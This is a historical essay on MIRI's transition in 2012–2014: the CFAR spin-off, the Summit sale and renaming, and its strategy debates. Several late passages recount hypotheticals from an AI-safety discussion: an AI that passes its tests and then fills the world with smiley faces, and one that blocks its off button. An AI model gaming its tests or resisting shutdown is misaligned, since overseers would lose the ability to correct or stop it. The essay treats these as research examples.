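Critch, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and Michael Smith, who also goes by Valentine, founded CFAR. Critch's *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)* and CFAR's mission page, as quoted in EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, both list these four founders. Critch dates the founding to "between 2011 and 2012", and the mission page gives 2012.

None of the Center for Applied Rationality's founders was an officer on its first tax return. Siviq's copy of the 2012 return, *Center for Applied Rationality*, lists William Ryan as president, Michael Keenan as treasurer and Divia Melwani as secretary, all unpaid and with no regular hours. The charity began that year with $250, took in $90,493, including $20,000 in program fees, and spent $3,219. That could not have covered five workshops, so the institute must have paid for nearly everything. One founder later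 confirmed that the first 2012 minicamps were still legally part of the institute, and said they included a class or two on AI safety.

Before CFAR was fully independent, donors to the Singularity Institute's July 2012 drive could earmark their gifts for it. Gifts without an earmark could pay only for the institute's research and outreach on AI. Tallinn, Kagan, Alexei Andreev and Brandon Reinhart put up a single pool of $150,000 to match gifts to both causes. That December the institute described CFAR as "now-separate" and told supporters that it would soon hold its own fundraiser.

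Salamon was the institute's main loss. According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), she gave up her research post to become CFAR's executive director. Of the four research fellows in September 2011, only Yudkowsky and Shulman remained in those posts, since Muehlhauser was now running the institute. ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality* shows that CFAR paid Salamon, Galef and Smith $42,000 each in 2013. The workshops, their curriculum and SPARC also moved to CFAR.

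Yudkowsky stayed at the institute and took no money from CFAR, though he considered its work a top priority for the human species. The institute also kept his unfinished rationality books and hired a best-selling science author to work on them. It kept LessWrong, although the site was about rationality, because it valued the site as a source of supporters and research. At the end of 2012 the institute was still improving the site's wiki, with updates to more than 120 pages, many of them about AI risk.

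Muehlhauser saw the spin-off as a substantial part of narrowing the institute's work mainly to Friendly AI research. Afterward, the institute no longer had to run or fund a teaching program.

### How separate the two became

In 2013 CFAR operated as a separate business, and its tax return declared no related organization. It had nine employees and ran seven four-day workshops, with about one instructor for every four participants. Each participant then had six hour-long calls with an instructor. Workshops and other programs brought in $214,544, or 38% of CFAR's income, so it depended on donors less than most charities do. It ended the year with net assets of only $3,727.

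The two charities still shared people and buildings. Jesse Liptrap was the institute's volunteer treasurer in July 2012 and CFAR's treasurer by 2014. Michael Blume, CFAR's secretary from 2013, had contributed to the institute's matching fund the previous winter. CFAR's 2013 address was 2030 Addison Street in Berkeley, and MIRI's 2014 return lists the seventh floor of the same building. Both later moved to 2036 Bancroft Way, the address on their 2018 *Form 990* returns.

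Concern about AI also influenced CFAR's teaching in ways its customers may not have noticed. CFAR dropped AI safety from its official program after the 2012 camps, but one founder later wrote that the subject remained a substantial personal motive and affected who was admitted. It was also a reason for keeping probability theory in the curriculum, because the founder thought students needed it to follow the argument about AI risk. According to the founder, Galef and some of the others probably did not share this motive. The founder came to think it had been a problem that CFAR helped MIRI and took money from donors worried about AI while teaching hobbyists who had not necessarily come for that.

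In July 2015, CFAR ran a three-week summer fellows program for MIRI. In July 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, awarded CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, despite doubts about the charity's management and the limited improvement it had seen there over the previous two years. Open Philanthropy named the fellows program as a possible exception, as it understood that the program had been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI".

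On 3 December 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on AI safety. Salamon's *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* (2016) compares the change to the old Singularity Institute's transition under Muehlhauser, which had replaced chaos with a simple structure. The comparison fits the management, but the change in focus worked against the split, since CFAR was returning to the cause its parent had wanted to pursue without it. Readers proposed dividing the work again between an AI safety organization and a rationality organization. Salamon guessed that there was not enough money or staff for a good standalone rationality organization. At the end of the month Galef stepped down as president to start a project to help decision-makers, and Salamon took her place.

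CFAR and MIRI worked together more closely after that. In February 2018 they held their first workshop on AI risk for computer scientists, then seven more that year and many in 2019. CFAR's *Official Records* lists MIRI among its recent funders, for programs aimed at AI safety researchers. One LessWrong commenter guessed that CFAR had become 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. Another participant in the discussion said that most of CFAR's effort between 2015 and 2018 had nothing to do with recruiting for MIRI, though some programs existed for that purpose and staff looked out for promising people at the rest.

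### CFAR in 2025 and 2026

CFAR stopped its workshops in 2020 because of the pandemic. In *Comment reply* (2022), Salamon concluded that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped in developing an art of rationality that helps with hard problems such as AI risk. Her main guess was that it had met the same obstacles as other self-help movements.

CFAR's legal entity became much larger. It came to include LessWrong, which the institute had kept in 2012, and its 2021 return lists the site along with the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI safe (CFAR, 2022). Most of CFAR's research activity is now called the Lightcone project, according to Cause IQ's *Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*. CFAR's assets rose from $4.4 million to $26.1 million in 2022, the year it bought the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel in Berkeley. In 2023 it paid eight team leads, who worked on LessWrong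 and Lightcone, about $1.7 million in total, and Salamon $23,482. By the end of 2024 it had net assets of only $578,787, after spending $3.8 million more than it received that year. The workshops had become a small part of the whole, so these figures show little about them. The mission statement on Charity Navigator's *Center for Applied Rationality* now begins with research into individual, collective and artificial cognition, including how to align machine intelligence.

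In September 2025, CFAR announced in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) that it was returning after "about five years of hibernation". It asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality" because it no longer wanted to look like the one official center for the subject. The break had not been complete, since CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* calls that month's event its first mainline workshop since 2022. A second pilot followed near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. During that winter's fundraiser, Salamon asked readers of *What's going on at CFAR?* whether CFAR had helped or harmed them, and where its blind spots were.

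In *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (June 2026), Davis_Kingsley and pregreene announced another workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area, from 30 September to 4 October. They planned to fill the first half with classes, mostly from the old curriculum, and to spend the second half helping people fit the new skills into their daily lives. They wanted it to feel like "a mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists".

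## Selling the Singularity Summit and changing the name

CFAR took over the Singularity Institute's rationality training during 2012. In December, the institute sold the Singularity Summit and its own name to Singularity University in a single deal, and eight weeks later it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

In MIRI's January 2013 newsletter, Muehlhauser wrote that Singularity University, the Summit's buyer, had approached the institute in late 2011 and that the deal closed a year later. The approach came a few months after the institute's strategic plan had called for a bigger Summit. For most of 2012, the institute was therefore preparing a conference it might soon sell.

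### What the Summit brought in and what it cost

According to *Singularity Summit*, MIRI's web page about the conference, each year's event had about 25 speakers over two days and usually drew over 800 people, somewhat fewer than attended in 2011. Press coverage included a front-page article in *TIME* magazine.

The Summit also put the institute in touch with people it would have had trouble meeting otherwise. The philosopher David Chalmers and the psychologist Gary Marcus both spoke in 2009, and the physicist Max Tegmark in 2011. By January 2013, Chalmers had published two papers on the singularity, Marcus was writing about AI safety for general readers, and Tegmark had a forthcoming book with a section on the subject. Muehlhauser credited Vassar with these relationships. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, spoke at that year's Summit.

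In August 2012, a ticket to the two-day summit at the Nob Hill Masonic Center in San Francisco cost $635, and MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) warned that the price would soon rise. Yet the institute reported only $295,086 in program revenue for all of 2012, slightly less than 465 tickets at that price would have brought in. If the audience was its usual size, many people probably came on cheaper or free tickets. This helps explain why such a prominent event made only a small profit.

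It also took a lot of work for such a small charity, mostly from Willey and Anissimov. Muehlhauser gave the sale as one reason each of them left. He also cited Willey's move to Michigan and, in MIRI's *March Newsletter*, major changes to the institute's public communications.

Timelines quotes a LessWrong post of February 2013 in which Joshua Fox, one of the institute's research associates, called the Summit "always off-topic" and closer to Singularity University's interests. The programs mostly support his view. Of the 24 sessions that MIRI lists for 2011, only Yudkowsky's had Friendly AI in its title, while other speakers covered regenerative medicine, the economy and swarms of robots. In 2012, Steven Pinker spoke about the history of violence and Carl Zimmer about viruses. But Muehlhauser also spoke that year about the promise and peril of the singularity, and Armstrong presented the study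 of AI predictions he had written with Sotala. The Summit gave them a large audience for these ideas, though most of the audience had probably come for other topics.

### The terms of the sale

Singularity University, which was taking over the Summit, taught business leaders, students and officials about fast-changing technologies at a campus in a NASA research park south of San Francisco. Kurzweil had co-founded the university and was its chancellor. He had also helped to found the Summit, with Thiel and the institute.

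Singularity University (2012) announced these terms in a press release on 6 December:

- Singularity University acquires the Summit.
- It also acquires "the Singularity Institute brand", including the web address singularity.org.
- The institute carries on under a new name, which it had not yet chosen.
- The institute remains a co-producer of the Summit in some later years.

The second term shows that the institute sold the rights to its old name. In its December newsletter, the institute told supporters that it would change its name to reduce confusion between the two organizations, but it did not mention that the buyer was getting the old name.

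One LessWrong commenter said that almost everyone who did not know both the Singularity Institute and Singularity University well mixed them up, including nearly every journalist. Another said that people who had heard of the singularity would answer "ah, Kurzweil!" In the press release, Muehlhauser blamed the word "singularity", whose meaning had broadened since the institute began. Singularity University planned to broaden the Summit in the same way, adding sessions on energy, biotechnology, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship, design and other subjects it taught, with AI and robotics as one track among several.

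Singularity University gained an established conference and no longer had to share the word "singularity" with the institute. The institute got money for research and gave up a name it had its own reasons to drop. Muehlhauser called the sale the nonprofit equivalent of a "successful exit", the investors' term for founders selling their start-up at a profit.

### The price and the Friendly AI fund

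Neither side announced a price, but the institute's tax returns allow a rough estimate. ProPublica's summary of the returns shows no income from "sales of assets" in 2010 or 2011, $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013.

The 2012 sum very likely came from the Summit, because the institute owned almost nothing else it could have sold for that much. At the end of 2011 its total assets were $439,304, and it had almost no investment income. The 2013 sum may be a second payment, but it could also include gains on other assets, such as donated investments. MIRI reported a loss of $129,329 under the same heading in 2014, which is very unlikely to have come from selling the Summit. If Singularity University paid both sums in full, the total was $698,130, more than two-thirds of what donors gave in 2012. The price was probably between about $330,000 and $700,000.

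The institute said it would put most of the money into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". The fund would not pay for daily operations or other programs. The institute had reason to stress this, because it began a fundraising drive on the day of the announcement, and supporters might otherwise have assumed that it no longer needed their help.

MIRI had no team yet, but in its winter appeal it promised to set up what a team would need and to "try hard to recruit enough top-level math talent to launch it". It had held its first research workshop a month before the appeal, partly to find out how large a team should be.

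The fund was probably a promise rather than a legal obligation. A charity has to respect a donor's restrictions on a gift, but it can usually repurpose money it set aside itself. The 2013 accounts are at least consistent with the promise. MIRI's spending fell from $1,314,099 to $702,093, partly because it no longer ran the Summit or CFAR's workshops. Its net assets more than doubled to $1,778,189, about two and a half years' spending at the new rate.

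MIRI did not spend much of the money on new staff in 2013, when pay for employees other than its executives fell from $188,729 to $80,257. In March 2014, fifteen months after the sale, MIRI announced four new researchers, two of them to work on Friendly AI.

### Choosing a new name

MIRI announced its new name in a blog post on 30 January 2013, after what it described as much discussion and market research. It did not say how many people it had asked, but they included researchers, who said they might feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organization's activities can change, so its name should be very general.

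MIRI found the same approach at universities and independent institutes such as the Stanford AI Laboratory, the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study, whose names don't commit them to a particular view. The old name tied the institute to the singularity, a prediction about the future that many AI researchers did not share. This had mattered less while the institute was looking mainly for supporters, but now it wanted to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, who would have to put the name on their papers and CVs.

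The post anticipated the complaint that the name "MIRI" gave little idea of what the organization did, and called this "a feature, not a bug". The name was also easy to spell and pronounce, and it suited the move towards technical research. But MIRI had not managed to buy miri.org or some of the other web addresses it wanted, so it settled on intelligence.org.

Most of the LessWrong readers who commented liked the change. Several had never liked the word "singularity". One thought it sounded pseudoscientific, and another said it had pretty much lost its meaning. Others preferred "machine intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because it sounded less worn. A few were lukewarm. One called the new name adequate but not especially inspiring, and another found it awkward to say aloud.

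One reader disliked the change but suspected this was nostalgia. A commenter suggested imagining that the organization had always been MIRI and was now proposing to become the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Few people would have welcomed that, though the commenter noted that keeping a name for a long time has some value in itself.

One reader who searched for "Miri" found an episode of *Star Trek* in which a disaster has killed the adults of an Earth-like planet. The surviving children think they are immune and refuse to help until the crew convinces them that the threat is real. Someone replied on behalf of the institute that nobody there had known the plot. Another reader's search turned up a town in Malaysia.

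### From singinst.org to intelligence.org

The institute had used singinst.org since 2000. It moved to singularity.org in the summer of 2012 and had to leave within a year. Timelines reconstructed most of these dates from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so some are approximate:

| Date | Web address |
|---|---|
| September 2000 | Earliest archived copy of the institute's site, at singinst.org |
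| June 2011 | singularity.org is an empty placeholder page |
| July 2011 | singularity.org leads to the institute's page of questions about the singularity |
| June 2012 | The main site moves to singularity.org, and singinst.org forwards visitors there |
| 6 December 2012 | Singularity University announces that it is acquiring singularity.org |
| February 2013 | MIRI's new site opens at intelligence.org |
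| March–July 2013 | singularity.org forwards visitors to intelligence.org |
| By August 2013 | Singularity University runs singularity.org |

The timing of the 2012 move is strange, because the institute redesigned its site and moved it to singularity.org at least six months after Singularity University first approached it about the Summit. Perhaps the name was not yet part of the discussions. In its winter appeal, the institute listed the launch of the redesigned Singularity.org among the year's accomplishments and also told donors that the sale would require another new website.

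MIRI introduced that website on 28 February 2013. Its home page featured research and research advisors prominently, to match the change of focus, and it had pages for people applying to be interns or research fellows. MIRI kept the recordings and transcripts of the Summit talks from 2006 to 2012 and put them on the new site. By March, email to the old addresses no longer arrived. MIRI did not open a Twitter account under its new name until July, or a YouTube account until October.

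### Whether the mission changed

In the January announcement, MIRI assured supporters that its mission "of course, remains the same", namely "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". This was consistent with its public statements, as its strategic plan of August 2011 had used the same words.

But the institute had been giving the tax authority a different mission, and it changed that one in 2013. Timelines collected the wording from each Form 990:

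| Returns for | Main purpose | Other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | None |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | Support new research and build a research community |
| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The same, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
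| From 2013 | To ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact" | Do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build such an intelligence |

The founders set out to build an AI. By 2010 the institute described its main task as working out how to build a safe one, and from 2013 building it was the last item on the list, to be done only if necessary. The new wording also allowed that someone else might create the first such system and that MIRI's part would be to make it safer. One LessWrong reader had joked that the old name should have been the Singularity Institute for or against Artificial Intelligence, depending on which seemed better at the time.

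The institute probably did not change its mind about all this between the 2012 and 2013 returns. The new main purpose is very close to the public mission of 2011, so MIRI was probably updating an old form to match what it had been telling supporters for at least two years. In the new return it even committed itself to raising awareness and to advising "laypeople around the world", even though it decided that year to do less outreach. The main purpose is still the same in MIRI's return for 2024. Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research*, a profile compiled from tax data, shows all four of the other purposes in the return for 2022, including one about advising "leasers", presumably a misprint for "leaders".

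### What became of the Summit

Timelines reports that Singularity University did not continue the Summit's original tradition, citing a 2017 Facebook post by Alyssa Vance. A recollection on social media is weak evidence, but MIRI's own records support it. MIRI's Summit page still describes an annual conference that it produces together with Singularity University, yet the page lists no talks after 2012. The two organizations seem not to have carried out their plan to share later Summits.

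Some of the Summit's character carried over to EA Global, a conference series for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. This comparison also comes from a 2017 Facebook discussion in which Sotala took part. Willey, who organized EA Global in some years, was a direct link between the two. The new series had a different subject, but it gave people who cared about AI risk a large event where they could meet.

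The more important successor for reaching academics was probably a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk charity that Tegmark had co-founded the year before, organized it. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky attended, as did Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director that June and later called the meeting the "turning point" at which top academics began to focus on AI risk. According to Shulman, the Summit had played "a key causal role" in getting Tegmark interested and the Future of Life Institute started.

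## Why the institute chose mathematics over outreach

MIRI no longer had a conference or a teaching program to run, and it had to decide how to use the time and money this freed. The staff spent dozens of hours on the question between January and March 2013 and consulted more than 20 outside advisors. On 13 April, Muehlhauser announced in a post called "MIRI's Strategy for 2013" that MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI.

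### The case against more outreach

MIRI doubted that further outreach would add much to what it had already achieved. Other groups were also taking over this work, with university prestige that MIRI could not match. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had recently increased its outreach on AI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a new group at Cambridge, had attracted press coverage the previous November.

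The argument about prestige was stronger than MIRI's doubts about the value of outreach, which it offered no figures to support. MIRI had also decided to do less outreach well before the post. In its review of the year's outreach, it dated the provisional decision to mid-2012, when it entered negotiations to sell the Summit. If the sale had failed, it would have kept running the conference. The April arguments therefore explain why MIRI didn't replace the Summit with something similar, but not really why it gave the Summit up.

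### Three kinds of research

MIRI sorted its research into expository, strategic and Friendly AI research, and divided the last of these into philosophy and mathematics:

| Kind of research | Purpose | Example | Plan for 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expository | Collect and explain existing arguments about AI risk | Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter on the intelligence explosion | Little new work |
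| Strategic | Learn how AI may develop and which actions would reduce its risks | Armstrong and Sotala's study of AI predictions | A minority of the research budget |
| Friendly AI philosophy | Clarify questions that nobody can yet state precisely | How to work out what people would value if they knew more and thought better | Low priority |
| Friendly AI mathematics | Solve problems that are already precise | The Löbian obstacle, an agent's difficulty in trusting a successor that reasons as it does | Main priority |

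Expository papers had been very useful. Thousands of people read them on the website, and the staff sent them to dozens of new contacts each month. But MIRI thought the basics would soon be well covered by a survey from Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and by *Superintelligence*, a forthcoming book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

MIRI still thought good strategic research was highly valuable, but could not easily buy it. Few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because experts had not clearly written up most of what they knew. Academics were also hard to interest because the work was speculative, crossed several disciplines and relied on assumptions they might not share, such as the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Philosophical research on Friendly AI had the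 same two drawbacks.

Mathematics did better on both points. A research workshop cost only about $5,000, and MIRI could try several kinds before hiring anyone. Any mathematician with the right background could quickly understand a clearly stated problem and enjoy working on it without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. MIRI also believed it had a comparative advantage in this work, because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to develop the technical side of Friendly AI.

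Strategy was still set to take more than half of the two research fellows' combined working time in 2013. Shulman was to spend nearly all of the year on strategic research, and Yudkowsky had already spent most of January to March on a paper about how fast an intelligence explosion might go. Strategy could still have been a minority of the budget, which also paid for workshops and other researchers, but the shift to mathematics was less complete than the announcement suggested.

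### Turning philosophy into mathematics

By choosing mathematics, MIRI put off the questions it understood least, including what a Friendly AI should value. It hoped people would eventually turn all of these into mathematical problems, as they had with other philosophical questions. Its examples included Kolmogorov's work on simplicity, von Neumann and Morgenstern's on rational choice, and Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information.

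Shannon's case shows what such a change involves. "Information" had been a vague word, and it was unclear how to measure the amount in a message. Shannon measured how much uncertainty the message removes. If an event has probability *p*, learning that it happened provides −log₂ *p* bits of information, so an unlikely event is more informative than a likely one. For a source whose possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the average is

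H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

A fair coin provides 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten provides only about 0.47 bits, because the result is usually the expected one. Shannon proved that any measure meeting a few reasonable conditions must have this form, apart from the choice of units. He also showed that H is the limit on compressing long messages from such a source without losing information.

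This settled a great deal, but Shannon achieved it partly by leaving out meaning. By his measure, a page of random letters contains more information than a page of a novel. An engineer designing a telephone line can ignore meaning, but a similar omission could matter very much in a theory of human values, because the part that is hardest to put into mathematics may be the part people care about most.

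MIRI's list also contained only successes. LessWrong readers argued about this in the comments on Wei Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013). Dai, who wrote often about AI strategy, observed that philosophers had fully solved almost none of their significant problems. A commenter replied that this was a selection effect, since people stop calling a problem philosophy once it is solved. Dai answered that the problems that left philosophy generally had solutions that people could check by proof or experiment, and he did not think the philosophical problems of Friendly AI were like that.

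Yudkowsky expected the true answers to fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusions. Dai pointed out that the answer to whether P equals NP fits in a single bit, yet the problem is still hard. He worried most that Yudkowsky would get an answer wrong while believing he had it right. Neither could prove his case, but MIRI's examples show only that a confused problem can sometimes be made clear, which is weak support for expecting the same of every problem a Friendly AI depends on.

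### Interest and relevance

MIRI cited the response to a draft of one of its results as evidence that mathematics attracted academics. It reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had commented within hours of the draft appearing online, and that several other professional mathematicians had commented too. This was impressive for a small charity with little academic standing, though commenting on a draft takes much less work than joining a research program.

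The larger difficulty is that a problem can interest mathematicians without having much to do with safety. Their interest suggests that the problem is well posed and not trivial, but it isn't evidence that solving it would make AI safer. People who don't share MIRI's reasons for choosing a problem also have no particular reason to drop it if it turns out not to matter for safety.

On 27 October 2013, MIRI leaders Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed the institute's strategy with Karnofsky and two Stanford researchers: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he and the two researchers kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad without really knowing what it was.

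In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Steinhardt said he didn't see why Yudkowsky cared about the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky answered that it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on. He did not consider it a big obstacle to building AI, and thought that it might have a simple solution or that a future theory might avoid it. He valued it because it offered a way to start studying how a system can reason about itself, and because he found it extremely hard to come up with any problem he could hand to someone else.

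MIRI chose its best-known problem largely because people could work on it. This was a reasonable way to begin a new field, and Yudkowsky was open about it. He thought it plausible, if sad, that researchers would learn nothing about self-reasoning from the work. He would have been much more surprised if self-modification was the wrong way to think about AI, and astonished if the intelligence explosion was the wrong thing to worry about.

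### What the visitors disputed

MIRI (2014) published the 62-page transcript in January with a summary of twelve disagreements. Steinhardt drafted the summary, Yudkowsky added his own replies, and everyone approved the result.

Much of the argument was about whether safety required mathematical proof. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that approaches based on logic were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky agreed that the outside world was too uncertain to prove theorems about, but he wanted something close to proof for the part of an AI that rewrites the AI itself, because a small chance of error at each rewrite would build up over many of them.

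Yudkowsky also distrusted testing, because an AI that becomes far more powerful will meet conditions nobody has tested. He imagined an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While it can do so only by making people happy, it passes 10,000 tests. Once it can produce smiles directly, it fills the world with smiley faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, because an AI with such a crude picture of people would not work well enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, but the programmers would have misunderstood its goal. He argued that an AI can notice its false beliefs when they lead to bad predictions, but has no comparable way to notice that its values are wrong.

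Karnofsky was willing to grant that some of these problems were real, but he thought it odd to work on them through pure theory in 2013, because researchers would later have more advanced AI to experiment on and to help them. Yudkowsky feared that there might be too little time left by then, and he was not sure that an AI could be both very helpful with such problems and safe.

They disagreed on several other points that affected how much theory was necessary in advance:

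| Question | Visitors | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Could people build a powerful AI that only answers questions? | Steinhardt and Amodei: fairly plausible | Very hard |
| Could they inspect its internal workings? | Steinhardt and Amodei: it should not be too hard | Often opaque at first, and only partly clear later |
| Would an AI naturally form moral concepts, such as who counts as a person? | All three: yes | No, because it doesn't need them to predict the world |
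| Is it easy to get people to act on safety? | Karnofsky and Amodei: relatively easy | Hard |

The visitors' most practical criticism was about whom MIRI was trying to recruit. Karnofsky believed the problem was too big for any team Yudkowsky could train himself and needed to become an academic field "like string theory". He wanted MIRI to talk more to people who worked on AI. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Muehlhauser was puzzled, because he saw engaging academics as a large part of his work. He suspected that the disagreement was mainly about which academics to approach.

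Yudkowsky had deeper doubts about an open field. People who proposed designs for Friendly AI rarely attacked their own ideas the way computer security experts learn to. The visitors thought this was normal for a subject that hardly anyone had studied seriously. Yudkowsky also worried that openly published research would help someone build an unfriendly AI first. He would have liked Karnofsky's plan more if he could picture how everyone might know how to build a Friendly AI five years after a time when nobody knew how to build any AI that powerful.

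Amodei and Steinhardt believed that a description in plain English was enough to get academics started, because academics are trained to make problems precise. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve 50% or even 80% of a problem before anyone else would take it up. Steinhardt conceded that doing so would attract more people, but mostly because MIRI would be offering them an easy paper.

Steinhardt proposed a problem that excited him much more than the Löbian obstacle. He asked how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn which goals it should pursue if it did not already know them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real question but could not state it as crisply.

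The two then tried to state precisely another problem, how to design an AI that lets people switch it off. Steinhardt suggested a program that must stop whenever it reads a 1. Yudkowsky said this missed the difficulty. If an AI is built to stack red blocks as high as possible, being switched off would leave it with a shorter stack, so it has a reason to put its hand in front of the off button. Steinhardt thought the hard version depended on other problems that someone should solve first. They did not agree on a formulation, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that stating a problem is a large part of the work. It also shows that MIRI could leave out a lot if it studied only problems it could already state.

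Steinhardt returned to the subject in a conversation with Muehlhauser on 21 January 2014. He now thought that MIRI's trouble with other researchers perhaps came less from the length of its arguments than from differences in culture and language. MIRI (2014) reports that he would have started from ordinary engineering: people rely more and more on autonomous systems, and poorly designed ones cause harm, so researchers need ways to rule out unacceptable errors. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along these lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people had not been excited by the approach.

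### The small team and the neglect of strategy

Readers on LessWrong asked what the mathematics was for. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a plan from the Singularity Institute era, had called for recruits good enough to win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Many readers saw the workshops as a step towards such a team and doubted that it could succeed. In *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a LessWrong writer was puzzled that Yudkowsky apparently expected a group as small as MIRI to beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. Another post, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, argues that developers who ignore safety would probably finish before anyone building a provably friendly design, and that even that design would pick up errors when people implemented it.

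MIRI's defenders gave two different accounts of what its work could achieve. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, the reply on MIRI's behalf was that nobody else appeared to be doing this work, and that success most obviously meant building a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser thought MIRI's chances of doing that before the rest of the world built a powerful AI were "pretty slim". He expected MIRI's value to come mainly from having more safety research available when such an AI was close.

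Muehlhauser gave this answer under Wei Dai's *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane* (2013), adding that MIRI was years from recruiting such a team. Dai still feared that theory meant for Friendly AI would help people build any kind of AI, and that researchers drawn by an interesting problem might pursue it into work that made AI more capable. Few talented people were working on strategy, and he saw no harm in recruiting more, but all of MIRI's workshops were on Friendly AI theory.

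Muehlhauser pointed out that most of MIRI's publications were about strategy and that it had paid Shulman's salary for years. He also expected technical work to answer strategic questions that nobody could settle by speculation alone, such as how hard Friendly AI is and how much of the research is safe to publish. When Dai asked what MIRI had learned so far, Muehlhauser answered, "Very little so far; we haven't been doing this for long."

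Muehlhauser also thought mathematics would help strategy because technical problems attracted exceptionally able young people, some of whom later turned to strategic questions. He gave the example of Christiano, who became interested through a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI, then talked with Shulman for more than 200 hours and became, in Muehlhauser's view, one of the most useful strategists. This one case shows that technical work can lead people to strategy, but not that it produces strategists faster than recruiting them directly.

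Dai was also amazed that Yudkowsky and Shulman had worked out so much about strategy without writing it down. Muehlhauser was frustrated by this too. He had paid people to interview them and write up notes, but this mostly failed unless he did the writing himself. During this exchange, he corrected the April post, which had expressed doubts about the value of more expository work in general. He narrowed this to work "of the kind we can easily purchase".

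By early 2014 Muehlhauser had moved further. In its review of the year's research, MIRI found that explaining old strategic ideas was usually worth more per hour than producing new ones, because it had a large backlog of them. It had also produced far more of both kinds of work than its plan implied: 12 papers and book chapters, 23 analytical blog posts and 16 interviews with experts. An interview took a few hours of staff time, while an in-depth post took 10 to 60. New evidence about the long-term future was so hard to find that Muehlhauser thought it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to double the odds of one answer to an important question relative to another.

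### How far outreach fell

MIRI cut back sharply on presenting its ideas directly to the public. Muehlhauser guessed from memory that its general talks in 2013, at two universities, three companies and a meeting of effective altruists, reached about 195 people, far fewer than a single Summit drew. MIRI also held two events in the Bay Area, for about 65 and 75 people, most of them close friends of the organization. It invited several major journalists to each, but neither event led to a major story.

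The institute kept some of its old audience. Its new website averaged 28,613 visitors a month, almost twice as many as singularity.org, and its newsletter gained about 900 subscribers. But Muehlhauser saw little benefit from most of the talks, and almost none from discussing AI risk at networking events. The argument had too many unfamiliar steps for people who had not already thought about effective altruism, rationality or global catastrophes.

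Indirect outreach, Muehlhauser's term for spreading ideas that might later make people receptive to MIRI's mission, did better. MIRI kept Yudkowsky on salary while he wrote more of his Harry Potter novel, and it gave away over 2,500 paperback copies of the first 17 chapters. The paperback stops partway through chapter 17, and visitors to the novel's website opened that chapter unusually often. From this, Muehlhauser estimated that the paperback brought in 100 to 400 readers a month. When he asked new donors and researchers how they had first come across MIRI, they named the novel more often than anything else.

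He concluded that MIRI should do even less direct outreach in 2014 and more indirect outreach. His evidence was suggestive at best, because he asked only people who had already become useful and so could not tell how many people read the novel for each one who became a donor. Even so, MIRI was paying its leading theorist to write fiction because it brought in supporters, although the charity had supposedly turned from outreach to mathematics.

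### The June 2014 plan

In June 2014 Muehlhauser confirmed the choice. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) called for even less outreach, an end to most strategic research once a few projects were done, and more money for Friendly AI. He believed MIRI had "tested and validated" its new focus and should now expand. Its goals for the next 6 to 12 months were to produce more research, recruit more researchers and raise money for both. The fundraising target for the year was an ambitious $1.7 million.

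He was more confident partly because the groups at Oxford and Cambridge and the new Future of Life Institute had succeeded at outreach, helped by their academic connections and impressive advisory boards. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, was raising the subject at AI conferences. MIRI had heard that AI researchers were starting to ask what technical work they and their students could do, and it planned to publish an overview of its research problems for them.

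This supports MIRI's decision to leave outreach to more prestigious groups. It also casts doubt on the idea that more outreach would achieve little, since outreach had led the researchers to ask. They were AI researchers, the group Karnofsky had wanted MIRI to approach in October.

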